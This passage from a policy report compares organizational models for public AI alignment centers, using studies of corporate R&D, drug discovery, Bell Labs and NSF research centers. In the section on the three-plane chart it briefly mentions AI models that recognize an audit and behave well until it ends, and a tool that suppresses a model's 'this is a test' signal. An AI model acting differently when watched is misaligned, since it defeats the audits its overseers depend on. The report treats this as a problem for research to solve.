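The example also partly justifies what companies do, because moving people takes time. If a researcher needs 0.1 years, or about five weeks, to settle into a team, a three-month assignment loses 40% of its length to the move and another 0.06 to staleness. Together, these losses exceed the benefit of joining the team. On a nine-month assignment they total 0.32, and joining is still worthwhile. It therefore makes sense to leave people in their departments for very short jobs, but the time lost to moving does not explain why companies form separate teams for long ones.

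### How project teams and departments performed

The MIT program tried to find out which arrangement produced better projects. Marquis and Straight collected data on 37 projects, each worth more than $1 million, that aerospace and electronics companies had carried out for 12 government agencies. They compared costs, timing and technical results with the contract, and asked both the company and the agency how well the project had gone. In July 1965, Marquis reported that no measure based on who answered to whom was related to technical success. But projects with administrative staff in the team had fewer cost and schedule overruns.

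At a conference that October, Marquis presented different results, in which functional organization came out ahead. *The Knowledge Base for Education of Research Managers* (Marquis, 1966) includes the discussion afterward. An audience member from Gillette asked why the results favored functional organization when people in consumer industries, who were spending their own money, still thought project teams worked better. Marquis answered that the data covered 35 large development projects for the government, and that the result held for both the larger and the smaller ones. Government agencies were by then insisting that bidders describe how they would organize project management. Another participant, Norman Kaplan, warned against applying such findings as soon as they came off the computer.

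Marquis returned to the question in 1969 with a study of 38 firms. Ford (1982), in *The Suitability of Matrix Management for Development Projects*, reports that projects run by functional departments earned higher technical ratings than those run by project teams but usually finished late and over budget. Project teams did better on time and money. This fits Allen's account of what each arrangement is good for, but the technical difference was small, and the July 1965 analysis had found none.

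Later, larger studies found less support for functional departments. Erik Larson and David Gobeli distinguished five structures, ranging from purely functional projects to dedicated project teams, with three kinds of matrix in between. The functional manager has more authority in a functional matrix, the project manager has more in a project matrix, and the two share it in a balanced matrix. Larson and Gobeli (1987) surveyed 500 managers with product development experience about the three matrix forms. Larson and Gobeli (1988), in *Organizing for Product Development Projects*, compared all five structures across 540 projects. Balanced and project matrices did about as well as dedicated teams on cost, schedule and technical performance, but there was little support for functional projects and functional matrices. According to Universitas Esa Unggul's *Project Organization Forms and Project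 Performance* (2020), the projects came from industries as different as pharmaceuticals, aerospace, glass and household goods.

Larson and Gobeli (1989), in *Significance of project management structure on development success*, found the same ranking across 546 projects after controlling for other causes of success. Project matrices kept to schedule better than balanced matrices and controlled costs better than dedicated teams. For a funder, this is evidence against leaving a project entirely to specialist departments, whose managers have other work to protect.

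It is weaker evidence against Allen's model. An average over hundreds of projects does not show whether departments do better when assignments are long and knowledge changes quickly, the conditions under which the model favors them. The measures also stop at the end of the project. A team can deliver on time but leave its engineers badly out of date for their next job, and the later project will suffer without anyone connecting the problem to the first one. For a government that wants foundational progress from its centers, this later harm could matter more than a missed deadline.

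### What a matrix costs

Allen recommends a matrix for people above the line, which gives each of them two managers. Katz and Allen (1981), in *Project Performance and the Locus of Influence in the R&D Matrix*, studied how the two managers should share control. They surveyed the staff of 201 project teams in two government laboratories, three nonprofits and five companies, and kept the 104 in which at least a quarter of the members had two managers. Staff said which manager had more influence over the details of their work, their pay and promotion, and their assignment to the project. Senior managers separately rated each team against what they had expected of it.

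Teams did best when project and functional managers had about equal influence inside the project across the three areas combined. Just under 36% of teams worked that way, while functional managers had more influence in about 44% and project managers in about 20%. Project managers had more say over the work in over half the teams, while functional managers had more say over pay in almost 80%. Performance was lowest where functional managers controlled pay. Engineers in such a team formally report to both managers but have good reason to listen only to the functional manager.

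Katz and Allen were surprised to find a different pattern for influence in the wider organization. Teams did best when the project manager had more influence than the functional manager, and worst when the two were equal. Success might have made those project managers powerful, so Katz and Allen looked separately at teams whose project manager had been there for less than two years, too short to build a reputation on the project. These teams' average ratings on a five-point scale were 3.56 with a stronger project manager, 3.22 with a stronger functional manager and 3.07 when neither was stronger. This makes reverse causation less likely, though a powerful manager may also have been able to pick an easier project or better staff.

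The government laboratories were an exception in that their projects did best when the project manager controlled pay and promotion. These projects could not be used to test the finding about wider influence, because the project manager was dominant in every one. Two laboratories are too few to base a public program on, but they are the closest cases in the sample to a public alignment center.

Sharing a researcher also takes time and patience. Ford describes specialists on several projects whose managers set and reset their priorities, and teams that stall because members clear every decision with their department heads. In Ford's experience, large organizations readily gave people two bosses but would not insist that both evaluate them, and Ford thinks the benefits disappear without joint evaluation. Research managers told Katz and Allen that matrix structures were often needed but frustrating,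 "a kind of necessary evil". Program managers and engineers surveyed by Najdawi and Liberatore at nine military and aerospace contractors were more positive. Their paper, *Matrix management effectiveness* (1997), found that matrix management was effective and that its success depended heavily on the program manager.

In the worked example, suppose a matrix keeps the researcher fully current and captures half of the coordination gain, 0.2, but takes up a tenth of the researcher's time in extra meetings, leaving a net benefit of 0.1. The value of joining the team outright is 0.4 minus the staleness. This value falls below 0.1 once the assignment passes 1.2 years, so a workable matrix shortens the time a researcher should spend in a problem team from 1.6 years to 1.2. If the meetings took up more than a fifth of the researcher's time, the matrix would be worse than leaving the researcher in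 the specialist group without one.

A technique center that lends staff to a problem center would face the same question about pay. If the technique center alone decides on promotions and rewards new methods, a researcher who spends nine months on an audit of old methods takes a career risk. The head of the audit could easily write half of the researcher's evaluation, but sharing control of the budget would be harder. Respect between specialties also seems to matter, judging by Floortje Blindenbach-Driessen's 2015 study of 142 projects in 95 firms. According to a summary in the trade publication GlobalSpec, mixed teams helped in companies organized by function, but not where departments failed to recognize each other's expertise.

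### From product engineers to research institutes

Allen built the model for people who design products, and some evidence suggests that researchers are different. In *The Relation of Internal Communication and R&D Project Performance*, Allen, Lee and Tushman (1977) asked roughly 345 professionals in one corporate laboratory whom they had talked to about work, on randomly chosen days over 15 weeks. Project performance, as rated by managers, was related to how much members talked with colleagues elsewhere in their division for development projects, but not for research projects. Talk among a project's own members had no significant relationship with performance for either kind, although research projects did worse when a few people dominated it.

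This result fits poorly with the model, in which a specialist group is supposed to keep researchers in contact with colleagues outside the project. However, it comes from only 14 research projects in a laboratory whose basic technology was fairly mature, so researchers may not have had many new developments to miss. Researchers may also keep up by reading. Allen accepted in 1986 that print might serve basic research scientists well enough, even though engineers made little use of it. If an interpretability researcher in a problem team still learns half of what is new by reading, the simple formula gives a staleness of 0.38 for a three-year assignment instead of 0.75, just under the coordination gain of 0.4. Alignment researchers who read a lot could then stay in problem teams for much longer than engineers.

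The output is different too. Allen's conflict arises because knowledge is divided into specialties, while products need several of them at once. When a center is meant to produce a better interpretability tool, the specialists and the project team are largely the same people, so there is no conflict to resolve until someone has to use the tool in an audit.

A further objection is that the model places individuals, while a government has to place whole institutes. *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks* gives some reason to think the same ideas apply on a larger scale. It argues that the way companies divide work with outside firms should depend on how much the components depend on each other and on differences in how fast the knowledge behind them changes. But it covers companies that design and make a product together, and a public funder has no finished product in which to see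 that the parts don't fit.

Decisions that make sense individually can also cause harm together. Suppose a country has 30 interpretability researchers and each could usefully spend a year on a problem team. If all 30 go at once, nobody is left to develop the methods they are supposed to keep up with. Allen's engineers could return to a specialty that other companies and universities had continued to develop. But in a young field, a few groups may be producing most of the new knowledge, so moving all the researchers out of one group slows the whole field.

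An institute can still use the model to choose employment terms that suit its remit. A problem center that hires interpretability researchers for ten years has set T at ten years, unless it periodically sends them back to a specialist group. If it borrows them for nine months instead, it can keep its remit and avoid most of the staleness. Borrowing is harder when the specialists work at another university, because distance makes coordination more difficult.

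### Whether AI assistants change the choice

In 1986, Allen expected computers to change the balance. They could help engineers keep up with their specialties, partly through artificial intelligence that searched the literature, or help project members follow each other's progress. Allen thought the second effect would be larger. If so, computers would do much of a project team's coordination, more people could stay in their departments, and the dividing line on the graph would move toward the lower left. The shift would be greatest for fast-moving specialties, where keeping specialists together helps most.

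Allen reasoned that a computer could find only what someone had written down, and that the engineer still had to "translate" it into something relevant to the job. Colleagues did that in conversation. A project's status was much easier to put on a screen, and Allen saw no reason to keep sharing it through periodic meetings and paper memos. The design of Boeing's 777 airliner soon fitted the prediction. According to GlobalSpec, about 300 teams used shared design software to see each other's work in real time, while engineers stayed in their own departments.

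AI research assistants in 2026 remove much of the obstacle that Allen described. An auditor can ask one to read the month's interpretability papers, pick out those relevant to a particular model, explain them in terms of the audit and try the published code. Allen thought only a colleague could provide this kind of translation. Unlike the journals of 1986, an assistant can also answer follow-up questions.

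An assistant still can't supply some of what colleagues know. Specialists hear about failed methods before anyone publishes the failures, if anyone does, and they know which impressive results their friends have been unable to repeat. They also raise issues that an auditor would not have thought to ask about. An assistant with access to a laboratory's internal notes and discussions could recover some of this knowledge, but a center may be reluctant to share those records with every problem team that borrows its methods.

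Assistants also help with coordination. They can summarize what each part of a project did overnight, or warn an interpretability researcher that the model under audit has changed. The choice of structure depends on whether they help more with coordination or with keeping specialists current. In the worked example, an assistant that halved only staleness would double the break-even point from 1.6 years to 3.2, so even the three-year assignment would favor the problem team. An assistant that halved only the advantage of sitting together would cut the break-even point to just under 10 months, as Allen predicted. An assistant that reduced both equally would leave it at 1.6 years.

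Assistants may also make the specialty change faster. If they doubled the pace of change while halving the share of new work that a researcher missed, the researcher would be no more current than before. Allen's main reason for expecting coordination to benefit more is now much weaker, but the prediction could still be right because of this faster change.

A funder could run a modest experiment to test whether interpretability researchers stay current while working on problem teams. It could randomly assign some researchers to problem teams for a year, keep the others in their interpretability group, and give everyone the same AI assistants. At the end of the year, all of them would choose and apply methods to an unfamiliar model, and judges who did not know where each person had worked would assess the results. If those returning from problem teams did as well as those who had stayed, the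 funder could safely lengthen the assignments. The funder would also need to record how often researchers who stayed with their group delivered something the project could no longer use, since better coordination software should make that rarer.

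## What industrial laboratories show about control of the budget

A specialist on loan to a problem team is likely to listen most closely to whoever decides next year's funding. Public alignment centers are too new to show how much this matters. But companies have been moving research budgets between headquarters and business units for decades, and economists can compare the results using the companies' patents.

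### Who pays for research in a company

Corporate headquarters funds a central laboratory, and the laboratory's director reports to headquarters. A business unit, which sells a particular range of products, funds its own laboratory, and that laboratory answers to the unit's managers. Many companies have both, so headquarters may pay for anywhere from none to all of the research.

Suppose a company has a paint division and a battery division, and a chemist in the paint division's laboratory invents a coating that might also make batteries last longer. The paint managers have little reason to pay for battery tests, because the battery division would collect the profit. Headquarters profits from both divisions, so it has more reason to pay. Longer-lasting batteries would be a spillover, a benefit outside the area that paid for the research.

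The paint laboratory resembles a problem center, since its managers judge it on results in one area and care little which methods it uses. The central laboratory is more like a technique center, because its expertise is meant to serve several areas. But the resemblance is only partial. A business unit sells products rather than answering a research question, and some units are built around a single technology. A central laboratory can also organize its staff by problem. And a government could pay for a technique center and a problem center from the same science budget, in which case both would count as centralized by the standards of the company studies.

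Those studies are therefore better evidence about where a center's money should come from than about what its remit should be. An interpretability center that has to earn its income by selling help to problem centers is in much the same position as the paint laboratory, even though it is named after a technique. A center for detecting hidden goals that has a ten-year grant from a science ministry can develop a tool that would mostly help others, provided the ministry gives it credit for doing so.

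### Patents from central and divisional laboratories

When two business units could both use a piece of research, they have to negotiate over who pays and who benefits. In *R&D, organization structure, and the development of corporate technological knowledge*, Argyres and Silverman (2004) predicted that central research would avoid some of this negotiation and so produce inventions with a larger and broader effect on later technology. They also expected central laboratories to draw on a wider range of earlier technologies. Their results supported the first prediction but were mixed on the second. Control of the budget mattered as well as formal authority, and the two reinforced each other. In a technique center that reports to a science ministry but depends on contracts from problem centers for its funding, formal authority and control of the budget would work against each other.

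A larger study, *The Organization of R&D in American Corporations* (Arora, Belenzon and Rios, 2011), covered 1,290 listed companies, 2,615 of their affiliates and 594,903 patents. It measured decentralization by whether a company assigned its patents to the inventing unit or to headquarters, and by whether it had a central laboratory. Centralized research tended to be more scientific, broader and more technically influential. Companies with decentralized research spent less on it and got fewer patents per research dollar, but their sales grew faster and investors valued them more highly. *Make, buy, organize*, a later paper from the same project, also found that centralized companies patented more per dollar.

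Patents per dollar is a poor measure of efficiency, though. Suppose two laboratories each spend $10 million and make ten inventions, but one patents eight and the other patents four. The first looks twice as productive even though both made the same number of inventions. Companies that centralize research may have a strategy of relying more on their own patented inventions.

The better sales growth of decentralized companies is just as hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues found central research more often in companies that had a narrow range of businesses, worked with complex technologies and relied less on acquisitions. A company that grows by buying others tends to end up with laboratories in several units, so growth may lead to decentralization rather than the reverse. But business units may also be better at putting research to use, which would matter as much to a government waiting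 for a working audit method as it does to a shareholder.

### What happened when companies moved the budget

Following the same companies over time removes some of these differences. Argyres, Rios and Silverman (2020), in *Organizational change and the dynamics of innovation*, used an annual survey in which members of the Industrial Research Institute, a trade association, reported what share of their research budget came from headquarters. Ninety-six companies answered often enough between 1991 and 2000 to be useful. They added other companies from the same industries, which they assumed had not changed their structure, to make a panel of 670 companies over 20 years. They then used patent applications to map which inventors in each company had worked together.

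Most of these maps consisted of many small groups with no links between them. The average company had about 47 separate groups, and one had 1,455. Argyres and colleagues measured how connected a company was by the share of its inventors who belonged to the largest group. If a company has 100 inventors and its largest group contains 20 of them, the share is 0.20. One joint patent between someone in that group and someone in a separate group of 15 raises the share to 0.35.

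In the main analysis, a complete move from business-unit funding to headquarters funding was associated with a rise of about 33% in this share. The company's patents also scored 0.088 (about 18%) higher on generality, the measure of how widely citations spread. That is roughly the difference between an invention that gets half its citations from each of two fields and one that gets 55%, 30% and 15% from three. A matching index of how many fields the inventions drew on rose by 8.5%, but the increase fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

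Few companies made such a complete change. About a quarter did not move their budgets at all, and only seven raised the headquarters share by more than 40 percentage points. A government choosing between paying 30% and 70% of a center's income as a block grant is considering a 40-point change. If the relationship is causal and linear, a 40-point increase would raise generality by about 0.4 × 0.088 = 0.035, which an evaluator could easily miss in a small sample of papers.

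Among the companies that centralized sharply, the effects on both collaboration and patents took about three years to become statistically significant and leveled off after five or six. This year-by-year pattern comes from very few companies, but it suggests that 18 months is too soon to judge a new funding arrangement.

Argyres and colleagues think new collaborations partly explain why the patents became broader, since the two changed together. A researcher who needs money from headquarters may look for partners in other divisions, who then bring ideas from their own fields. However, the measured changes in collaboration accounted for only 13% to 18% of the relationship between centralization and broader patents. Much of the rest could come from researchers proposing broader projects because headquarters prefers them. The delay doesn't show which explanation is right, because a broader project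 also takes years to produce a patent. Headquarters may also have taken over the budget because it had already decided to pursue broader research, and Argyres and colleagues do not claim to have established causation.

Nine companies moved in the opposite direction by more than 40 points, giving business units control of more of the budget. Their networks and patents did not clearly become narrower. This may be because working relationships outlast the funding that prompted them, and any reorganization introduces people to new colleagues. That would be good news for a government that wanted to build up a technique for a few years and then hand the money to problem centers. But no company in the sample made large changes in both directions, so the study did not observe what happens when a company centralizes its budget and later reverses the decision. It could also have missed a moderate effect,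 because so few companies decentralized and the margins of error were wide.

### Drug discovery by discipline or by disease

Drug companies are the closest parallel to alignment centers because they can organize scientists by discipline, such as chemistry or pharmacology, or by disease. A disease such as diabetes is a problem in the sense used here, because many methods might work against it and patients don't care which one does.

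Merck tried to combine organization by technique with organization by problem. In Pharmaceutical Executive's *Reshaping Basic Research at Merck* (2008), the company's head of basic research, Kathleen Metters, explains that Merck had plenty of expertise in subjects such as chemistry but made less use of its expertise in particular diseases. Laboratories in New Jersey, Montreal and Japan all had diabetes projects because each had become interested in the disease independently. In 2006 Merck introduced a balanced matrix, with leaders for disease areas and leaders for scientific functions. After about six months it was clear that the network of independent sites could not work that way, and Merck later decided to put each disease area at a single site.

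Merck knowingly gave up some chances for people working on different diseases to learn from each other, chances that Metters considered "much more theoretical than actual". Metters was an executive defending a plan that Merck had announced alongside 7,200 job cuts, and expected the plan to take three to five years to settle. The case is still a useful example of duplication that nobody chose. An alignment funder could get the same result if it let three technique centers choose their own problems and all three picked deception.

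Other companies have given disease units more independence. Pharmafile's *Big Pharma R&D* describes how leaders of GSK's research units had clearer incentives and more freedom to make decisions suited to their therapeutic area, though the units were likely to have difficulty dealing with each other. *The knowledge‐incentive tradeoff* (Eklund, 2022) compared centralized and decentralized research across the pharmaceutical industry between 1995 and 2015. Companies with centralized research created fewer inventions, but these were more novel on average. Decentralized companies were better at moving their inventions through development. Eklund's explanation is that central research lets scientists combine knowledge from across the company, while separate units can reward people more effectively for results.

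Higher average novelty does not necessarily mean more highly novel inventions in total. If a centralized company makes 10 inventions and 40% are highly novel, it has four, fewer than the five from a decentralized company that makes 25 with 20% highly novel. Novelty is also different from foundational progress, because a molecule unlike any other can still lead to no further advances.

Decentralized units also buy more of their ideas from other organizations. *Mind the Gaps*, a study of 12,047 new drug candidates at 49 companies from 1996 to 2015, found that companies with decentralized research got 41.3% of their candidates from outside, compared with 35.6% at companies with centralized research. Most of the difference came from licensing and from moderately novel candidates. *Mind the Gaps* proposes that a unit can manage simple inventions with what it already knows, while any company needs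 outside help with very novel ones. Separate units have the most trouble with moderately novel inventions because these require knowledge scattered around the company.

A problem center could compensate in the same way, by bringing in methods from universities and companies. That works as long as someone else is developing those methods. If every government organized its alignment research by problem and expected to borrow interpretability tools, few good tools might be available.

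### Keeping disciplines strong inside disease research

Economists Rebecca Henderson and Iain Cockburn studied internal data on individual research programs at ten large drug companies from 1965 to 1990. Their 1994 paper, *Measuring Competence?*, distinguished "component" competence, which is skill within a discipline or disease area, from "architectural" competence, which is the ability to combine such skills and develop new ones. Together, these appeared to explain a significant part of the difference in research productivity between companies.

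Component competence might belong to a single technique or a single problem. To apply a technique to a problem well, a company needs architectural competence, the ability to bring the two to the same people at the right time. Organizing by technique or by problem does not automatically provide that ability.

In *Scale, Scope and Spillovers* (1993), Henderson and Cockburn also examined whether it helps to run many programs in one company. They found no evidence that larger companies or larger programs were more productive simply because of their size, but programs did benefit from sharing fixed costs, using knowledge from other programs and absorbing discoveries made elsewhere. The published version, *Scale, Scope, and Spillovers* (1996), did report an advantage from size, so the finding on size is less certain than the benefit of a varied portfolio, which appears in both versions. This gives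 a government reason to be careful about splitting a small field among many single-problem centers. If it does split the field, it needs some way for a result in one center to reach the others.

The science of drug discovery was changing at the same time. Until the 1970s, researchers mostly tested large numbers of compounds on animals, often without knowing why a drug worked. For example, they might inject compounds into dogs with high blood pressure to find a treatment for it. In 1978 Squibb announced captopril, a blood pressure drug that its scientists had found with a laboratory test for a specific biochemical mechanism. Cockburn, Henderson and colleagues, in *Pharmaceuticals and Biotechnology*, explain that such tests were more sensitive and let companies screen a wider range of substances. Disciplines such as biochemistry became more valuable to disease researchers because they provided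 a better way to search for drugs.

Alignment research may or may not develop the way drug research did. Testing a model's behavior without looking inside it is a bit like testing compounds on animals, and it can work well, as the older drug methods did for decades. Interpretability researchers hope to provide something more like a test for the mechanism. In AuditBench, however, the tools that did not use the model's internals performed best, so interpretability has not yet had a success comparable to captopril.

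Once the new methods started to produce results, companies needed scientists who kept up with biology and also found drugs. Hoffmann-La Roche split the two jobs by setting up a separate institute for fundamental biology, but few companies followed. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern found in their fieldwork for *Balancing Incentives in Pharmaceutical Research* (2004) that separate groups like this tended to become "ivory towers", which published many papers and contributed little to drug discovery. More often, companies formed small teams of four to seven people with PhDs, who had to stay at the forefront of their disciplines and also work together to turn what they knew into promising compounds.

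This arrangement makes each scientist balance the demands of a discipline against those of a disease, and it fails if the company rewards only one. A scientist whose promotion depends only on papers will spend less time on compounds, and one whose budget depends only on compounds will stop reading the literature. Some companies therefore promoted people partly on their standing among scientists elsewhere, and gave research groups larger budgets when they produced more important patents than expected. In a study of nine companies over 15 years, those that strongly rewarded basic research were also more likely to strongly reward applied results. The sample was small, and the study did not test whether combining the two rewards produced better drugs.

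A public alignment center could copy this directly. A center organized by problem could promote its interpretability researchers partly on what other interpretability researchers think of their methods, and give their team more money when an audit catches something. It would need outside judges for the promotions, because the head of an audit is poorly placed to judge whether a method is new.

Disease-area managers could also slow the arrival of a new technique. *The Diffusion of Science-Driven Drug Discovery* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 1999) used publication rates to track how fast companies adopted the new approach between 1980 and 1993. As late as 1991, one research manager still asked, "Why should I let my people publish?" (quoted in Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, *Untangling the Origins of Competitive Advantage*, 2000). Initial differences between companies took more than ten years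 to fade, even though the approach seemed to raise productivity considerably. The pace also depended on which disease areas a company's sales came from, independently of its market position, and people in the industry told the researchers that the relative power of disease-area "owners" influenced decisions. If a country's strongest problem center works on a problem that interpretability doesn't help with, it may have both the influence and an honest reason to argue against funding interpretability at all.

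### The public science behind company research

Drug companies could organize around diseases partly because public funders paid for much of the underlying biology. The chapter by Cockburn and colleagues includes case histories of 21 drugs that two industry experts considered the most important for treatment between 1965 and 1992. Companies developed only five of them with essentially no input from publicly funded research. How well companies drew on public science also correlated with differences of up to 30% in their research productivity. However, the companies with the best connections to public science also tended to employ more star scientists, so those connections may not explain the whole difference.

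By 1995 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was spending more than $8.8 billion a year, about as much as all American drug companies spent on research. The Alignment Project, by comparison, has £27 million. A country that copies the disease units of a large drug company without a funder like the NIH to support them copies only half of the system.

The NIH is mixed evidence for technique centers, however. Most of its institutes are named for diseases, organs or stages of life, such as cancer, the eye and aging, yet they fund a great deal of basic biology. A center named for a problem can fund foundational work if its funder interprets relevance broadly. This depends on whether the people who approve projects can accept a proposal that may help with cancer in 20 years and might help with something else sooner.

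### Bell Labs

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, is the usual example of an industrial laboratory that did foundational work. Its scientists invented the transistor in 1947, and Claude Shannon published his theory of information there the following year. The laboratory had research departments for disciplines such as physics, chemistry and mathematics, as well as systems engineers who studied the telephone network, worked out what it would need and brought those needs to people who might be able to meet them.

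The transistor came out of a group of physicists, chemists and circuit specialists at Bell. Managers brought them together to study solid materials because they wanted something better than the vacuum tubes and mechanical switches that the telephone network relied on. The group had a practical purpose, but its scientific subject was broad and it had no deadline for a product.

AT&T could afford this because it had a near-monopoly. Local telephone companies in the Bell System paid AT&T a percentage of their revenue, which supported research and systems engineering. Western Electric, the manufacturing arm, paid to develop particular products. The research departments therefore had income that did not depend on any one product manager, while the development staff had to satisfy Western Electric as their customer.

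The systems engineers' role would be the easiest feature for a public alignment center to copy. The center could employ a few people whose whole job is to follow new AI models, write down the failures that matter and take them to the specialists. AISI's Alignment Team already does something similar when it breaks a safety case into subproblems. A center could also fund research and applied audits from separate budgets, so that urgent audits don't use up the money for long projects. Long-term income is harder to copy. A government can promise a center ten years of funding, but a later government can usually cut it, whereas telephone calls provided a continuing source of income.

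Bell Labs also had one network to improve and a factory to build what it designed, whereas an alignment center depends on companies to give it access to their models and to adopt what it finds. Bell Labs is famous because it succeeded. Few people write histories of laboratories that had similar departments and steady money and produced little, so this one case can suggest ideas for a center but is weak evidence of how likely they are to work.

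### Alignment teams at AI companies

At the start of 2026, the leading AI companies organized some research teams by technique and others by problem. Anthropic's research page has listed an interpretability team, which is named for a technique, alongside teams that work on alignment, study AI's effects on society, and look for dangerous capabilities (the "red team"). Google DeepMind described a similar mixture in 2024, with subteams for interpretability and scalable oversight inside a larger alignment group, and a separate team for the risks of its most advanced models. DeepMind's interpretability team has since begun choosing problems before techniques.

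Unlike a free-standing national center for interpretability, these technique teams belong to a larger group with a problem to solve. If an interpretability method doesn't help with an audit, the group's managers can move people to other work. A government with a separate center would have to change the center's remit or close it.

OpenAI's experience shows that a team can be promised resources and still have trouble getting them. In July 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team was like a small center organized by problem, and it used several techniques, including weak-to-strong generalization and interpretability. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. The company dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike,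 wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed.

A company's alignment teams share chips with the people who train and sell its models, so whoever allocates the chips controls much of the research, regardless of the research budget. A public center would have the same problem if it had to apply to a national computing facility for every large experiment. AI Forge provides computing separately from its grants, so its teams need to know before they start who decides how much computing they get and whether that person can take it back.

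## What evaluations of NSF centers found

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds university employees working in university buildings, so it has to write whatever control it wants into the award. A company's managers, by contrast, can move a laboratory's budget back to headquarters at any time. NSF began funding materials research laboratories at universities in the early 1970s and has tried several kinds of center since. The best known are its Engineering Research Centers (ERCs), which began in 1985. *A New Vision for Center-Based Engineering Research* (2017), a National Academies study that NSF commissioned, reports that NSF had funded 67 ERCs by then, paying each $3 million to $5 million a year for up to ten years.

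### From competition to closure

NSF usually lets applicants choose the subject of an Engineering Research Center. A core group of academics at one university proposes it, although NSF occasionally asks for proposals in a broad area such as nanotechnology or manufacturing. The National Academies call this process "bottom-up" and contrast it with DARPA and the Department of Energy, which choose the topics for their own centers. NSF does specify how centers work, requiring each one to bring several disciplines together, aim at a whole engineered system, work with companies, and teach students to do the same.

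Academics who choose their own center's focus will probably pick something they are already good at, which is one reason to expect a bottom-up competition to produce centers organized by technique. It would also create no center for a problem such as hidden goals if no strong group wanted to work on it, and it could fund two strong interpretability groups.

According to the ERC Association's *NSF Program Management*, a history of how the agency ran the program, outside reviewers and a panel then read the proposals, and NSF visits promising applicants before it decides. NSF later added a round of preliminary proposals to spare applicants the work of writing full ones, and this lengthened the time from announcement to award from one year to as much as two. If an alignment center were chosen this way, several generations of AI models could come out between the time its remit was set and the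 time it opened.

The award is a cooperative agreement, a cross between a grant and a contract. It records the goals from the center's own proposal and makes further funding depend on progress toward them, but leaves the researchers free to change how they pursue them. Lynn Preston, who designed the oversight system, wanted this because of an earlier NSF program that gave large awards for applied, interdisciplinary projects. Preston visited the winners and found that a few had written their proposals to fit the program's remit, then taken the money and carried on with their usual research.

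A team of academics and industry experts, led by an NSF program director, visits every ERC once a year. The visits in the third and sixth years are stricter. In the third year, reviewers check whether the center has organized itself to pursue its goals. In the sixth, they check whether it has a convincing test bed, a working setup in which the parts of its system run together. In 1987, two of the first six centers failed the third-year review because they still worked too much like ordinary academic groups. NSF decided to end their funding when their first five-year agreements expired, and cut it by a third in each of the remaining two years so that students would not lose their support all at once.

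NSF also used milder penalties. When another early center appeared to ignore the system goals in its proposal, the agency released only half of the next year's money and held back the rest until the center changed its research plan.

Of the 64 Engineering Research Centers that operated between 1985 and 2014, eight (12%) failed a renewal review, and another five had to repeat the later of the two reviews before they passed. The true failure rate is probably higher than 12%, since some of the 64 were still young in 2014. NSF counted 31 centers that had completed their full term by 2015. Among those 31 and the eight that failed, the failure rate is about one in five. Either rate shows that centers faced a real risk of failing a review.

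The most recent center to fail had started in 2003. Later centers may have been better, or the reviewers may have become more lenient. NSF had also changed the annual visits in the early 1990s, using them mostly to give advice and saving its verdicts for the renewal reviews. People close to the program wrote the history. They call the approach "tough love", but they admit that the oversight became too prescriptive over time and warn other funders against micromanagement.

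At first an ERC could expect 11 years of NSF money. The National Science Board, which governs the agency, later set a ten-year limit for all centers, which applied to ERCs starting in 1998 or later. In the pattern the history describes, annual funding rises from $2.5 million to $4.2 million over eight years as a reward for good performance, then falls over the last two while the center looks for other income.

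According to NSF, more than 80% of the centers that completed their term still operate in some form, usually with fewer staff and less money. In a 2010 survey, these centers reported that losing NSF's name had made it harder to raise money from companies and states, and that education and outreach programs were the hardest to keep going. A public alignment center that has to find new backers in its tenth year should expect something similar. The work that outside sponsors want would survive best, and that might not include long-term foundational research.

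### Centers and university departments

A professor who joins an ERC normally stays in a department such as electrical engineering. The result is a matrix, in which researchers are grouped by center as well as by discipline. Unlike the companies that Katz and Allen studied, though, a university gives the two sides very unequal power. Cummings and Kiesler point out in *Organization Theory and New Ways of Working in Science* that university centers typically cannot hire tenure-track faculty and depend on temporary budgets, which leaves power and stability with the disciplines.

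Katz and Allen found that the teams that performed worst were those where the functional manager controlled pay. A department that decides on tenure is in much the same position as that manager. The director of an alignment center could offer a young interpretability researcher computing, students and interesting colleagues, but not a permanent job. The National Academies list departmental incentives among the main obstacles to university centers, along with the "role fatigue" of professors who do two jobs.

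The same arrangement also helps in a fast-moving field. An ERC lasts a decade, long enough for specialists on a separate project team to fall behind, but professors who keep their department posts still teach their subject, attend its seminars and supervise students in it. A government could therefore organize a university center around a problem without cutting the specialists off from colleagues in their field, and could close the center without putting its professors out of work.

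### The three-plane chart

ERCs plan their research with a chart that has three levels, called planes: fundamental knowledge at the bottom, enabling technologies in the middle, and whole systems and their test beds at the top. The National Academies' *Strategic Planning and Organizational Infrastructure of Engineering Research Centers* describes technology as developing upward through the planes, but planning runs from the top down. The ERC Association's *Best Practices for Strategic Planning* tells centers to start from the system they want, identify the barriers to it, and derive research goals from those barriers.

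Suppose an alignment center chose a reliable audit for hidden goals as its system. One barrier is that models may recognize an audit and behave well until it ends. An enabling technology to overcome this would be a tool that suppresses a model's internal signal for "this is a test", like the one Anthropic's researchers used on Sonnet 4.5. To trust the tool, the auditors would need fundamental knowledge, such as how a model represents the belief that someone is testing it and what else changes when they suppress the signal. The center would write down all three levels, and reviewers would ask each year how the work on one helped the others.

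The chart reduces a weakness of each kind of center. A technique center can improve its tools for years without combining them into a system, but under the chart it has to show reviewers one. A problem center judged only on results might neglect the bottom plane, but under the chart it has to report what it is learning there. Like an ERC, AISI's Alignment Team plans backward from a goal, but its goal is to justify a claim rather than to build a system.

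The chart works best when people already know what the barriers are. A researcher who wants to explore a network without a specific goal has no barrier to put above the work on the chart, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team kept some of its sparse autoencoder research for that kind of exploration. Test beds can also dominate. Weak test beds were a particular problem for the five ERCs that had to repeat their later renewal review, so a center with excellent tools and no working system could have been in trouble. In alignment, a test bed built around one AI model would be out of date long before the sixth year. The center would have to promise an audit that works on whatever model is newest, and such an audit is harder to build and much harder to fake.

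The chart also makes ERCs difficult to classify. The National Academies describe the centers as aimed "fairly narrowly" at particular technologies, and many of the centers' names fit that description, such as power electronics at Virginia Tech and wireless microsystems at Michigan. But the center at Johns Hopkins developed computer-integrated systems for surgery, so its remit named both a technology and a use. Even a center named only for a technology had to choose a system and satisfy companies that might want it, so ERCs are best understood as technique centers that each also had a problem to work on.

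### What the evaluations measured

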